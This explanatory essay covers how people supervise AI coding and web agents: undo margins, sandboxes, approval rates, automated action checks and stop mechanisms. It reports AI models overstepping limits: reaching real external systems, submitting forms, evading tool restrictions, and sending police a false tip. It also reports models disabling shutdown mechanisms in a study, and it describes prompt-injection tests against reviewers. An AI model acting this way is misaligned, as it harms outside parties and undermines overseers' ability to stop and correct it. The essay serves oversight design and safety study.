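People can correct an agent's mistake until the harm becomes permanent, so a designer can give them more time by delaying that point. The margin is the time available minus the time needed to notice and fix the mistake. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder. If the deletion is final, the margin is negative, because nobody can react before it finishes. If the system keeps deleted folders for 30 days, and the owner needs 5 days to notice the loss and 1 day to restore the folder, the margin is 24 days.

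Undo doesn't help once information has leaked. A company can take down a file that an agent published by mistake, but not the copies that strangers have made. Undo also fails if the agent can delete the backups.

A sandbox is a closed-off environment where the agent can work without reaching anything important. Most mistakes there are harmless, so the person can review the result without rushing. But sandboxes need upkeep, because someone must configure each new capability and allow network access for any task that uses it. Mistakes in the setup can be serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Someone should therefore test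 the sandbox before the agent starts, for example by trying to reach an outside website from inside it.

A spending limit caps the damage an agent can do. If an agent that buys advertisements wastes $50 a minute and its owner checks on it every half hour, one mistake can cost $1,500. With a limit of $200, the agent stops after four minutes, and the owner can take all day to work out what happened. A limit on how many emails an agent may send works the same way.

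Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and classed 0.8% as irreversible. A person who had to approve only those would see 8 prompts per 1,000 actions. But the figure relies on Claude's own classification of each action, and a reversible action can still do harm, such as by taking a shop's website offline for an afternoon.

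### How people supervise Claude Code

The same study reports how people supervise Claude Code. Anthropic measured its own product, used Claude to do much of the classifying, and benefits if customers let its agents do more.

New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, gave Claude Code full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

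Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the figures do not show that they supervise any better. New users can refuse an action at the approval prompt instead of interrupting, so some of experienced users' extra interruptions may just replace refusals. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. The Decoder, in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, interprets the same data as showing that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Experienced users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

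Few people seem to have interrupted to avert a disaster. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. In another 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other people already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Interrupting is clearly useful for steering the work, but these data cannot show whether people would stop a dangerous action in time. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

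An agent can also stop itself to ask for guidance. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. It paused most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its pauses), and another 11% of pauses were requests for approval. Such pauses are a kind of deferral, and they mean the person doesn't have to keep watching. They help only if the model can detect when it needs guidance, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

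People keep more control over the goal than over the steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. This division resembles the nested control loops of a cockpit. An expert's prompt typically led to about 12 actions and a novice's to about 5. These findings suggest that people may do better to focus on the plan than on each command.

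### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code's users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so the approval rate alone is not enough to tell whether users read the prompts. Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 actions, of which 30 are bad. A reviewer who reads every prompt and refuses exactly those 30 has the same 97% approval rate as one who refuses 30 at random and stops about one of the bad ones.

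Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they are evidently willing to say no. This doesn't prove that they neglect the other prompts, because people may reject a safe plan just because they want something different. Their settings are better evidence of impatience. The August post reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the program to stop asking about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Users who have turned off the prompts aren't reviewing actions beforehand.

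*The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, discusses an earlier approval rate of 93% and finds the picture more nuanced than "nobody reviews anything". Measuring how well people review actions requires planting some that they should refuse.

### Manual review against an automated check

Anthropic ran such a test before changing Claude Code's default. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. An automated check reviews actions in place of the person and tries to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the check looks for any such work. In October the company said it would extend the default to most Claude apps.

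1,053 paid testers worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053), while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands (937). The testers refused only 6 commands that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

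Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic presents habit as the main problem with manual review, but habit cannot fully explain why testers approved so many dangerous commands early on. Some may not have understood the commands. Others may not have cared because the code was not theirs, so people guarding their own work might do better.

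Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds to answer. At the testers' rate, people would spend about ten hours answering prompts for every dangerous command they stopped. That could be worthwhile if the command would have erased a company's customer records, but it is hard to justify if an automated check stops more dangerous commands and takes almost none of the person's time.

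Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the planted test because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also leaves out any harm in sessions that the safety systems did not flag.

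The company's earlier engineering post reports worse results. The check missed 17%, or about 9, of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user wrote as consent. For example, a request to clean up a pull request does not clearly permit an agent to overwrite a project's shared history.

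According to the engineering post, auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August post still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers depend on). Together these results make a good case for replacing careless approval with an automated check, but a much weaker case for replacing careful approval.

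Two outside groups worked with Anthropic to test the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile instructions hidden in material such as web pages could redirect an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without it, so the result mainly reflects the models' own resistance. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are a clearer test of automated review. Attacks on it succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

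After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. This is a sensible backstop, but it requires the person to take over when the agent keeps running into trouble. They may have been doing something else for an hour and now have to judge an action. A good display would show the blocked actions and why they were blocked before asking for a decision.

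### When the agent may not stop

Telling an agent in words to stop is less reliable than pressing an autopilot's disconnect button, because the model has to interpret the message and act on it. The agent may also have started other programs or agents that keep running.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The models submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data and limits in their own tools, and in one kind of case exploited a basic software flaw. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects.

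According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of this behavior as persistence. When a model could not finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Such an agent can also weaken an approval system, because it may respond to a refusal by trying another route to the same result. Claude Code's check therefore returns each refusal with an instruction not to work around it, and the limit on repeated blocks brings in a person if the instruction fails.

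In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times, apparently because it predicted that another confirmation page would follow. A model can break an instruction to stop without resisting it, by misidentifying the final click. A safer design would prevent the agent from submitting the form and require a person to press the final button.

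People cannot interrupt an action they do not know about. On July 18, while working through example tasks on web pages, the same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic discovered it on September 28. The police had treated the tip as spam, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. When the company tried its detection and blocking tools on the reported cases, they stopped all of them, though such tools should at least be able to stop known cases. The company is also fixing or removing training environments that reward models for working around restrictions.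 That may help more in the long run, since a model rewarded for getting past obstacles in training is likely to do the same when deployed.

A stop mechanism is more dependable if it works from outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check for internal tests that detects attempts to probe aggressively or escape the test environment. The check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This doesn't depend on the model's compliance, but the check still has to recognize the attempt.

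Few published studies measure whether models comply with an interruption. Anthropic's usage study counts how often people interrupted Claude Code, not how quickly or completely it stopped. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* that several leading models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when told not to interfere. In some cases they did so up to 97% of the time. The setting was artificial and developers have since released newer models, so the result can't be used as a failure rate for today's agents, but it is a good reason to test whether they comply.

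### Microsoft's draft code and the case against constant approval

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the AI models it builds. According to the summary in Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and must stop working when their authorization expires. They should use only the access a task requires. Neither the organizations that run the models nor their users can switch off the human control requirements.

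Under Microsoft's code of conduct, a model should fail a task if finishing it would break one of the code's rules, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* adds that any violation would count as a failure. The rule targets the kind of persistence that Anthropic found. However, agents that follow it will give up on some tasks they could have finished with a harmless workaround. The rule also works only if the model detects that a restriction applies.

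Microsoft had not trained any model on the draft code, and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek news report, describes planned evaluations of 15 basic behaviors. One scenario tests whether a model halts a file transfer without reversing the completed steps on its own. Reversing them, even to be helpful, would be an action nobody had authorized, and it could delete the only good copy of a file. The examples published with the code are synthetic conversations, so a company would also need to test an agent connected to real files.

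Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a related proposal in October, reported by The Next Web in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. He argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorized person should always be able to stop it mid-task. When companies suspect an employee, they cancel the employee's passwords and close the accounts rather than rely on the employee's cooperation, and they can do the same to an agent.

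In its February usage study, Anthropic argued against requiring people to approve every action, because such rules would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It wanted to focus on whether people can monitor agents effectively and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. But the planted test and the earlier experiments on complacency support the argument.

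A company can accept both this argument and Nadella's proposal, because a person can be able to stop an agent at any moment without having to approve each step. Being able to stop the agent doesn't protect against an action that finishes in two seconds and nobody can undo. Those actions still need approval beforehand, and people are more likely to read approval prompts if there are only a few.

The company should also test the stop as it would any other takeover. Testers should interrupt the agent halfway through a file transfer and while several other agents are working for it, then check the state of the files. They should then repeat the test by withdrawing the agent's access without sending it a message, because that method has to work if the agent ignores a stop message.
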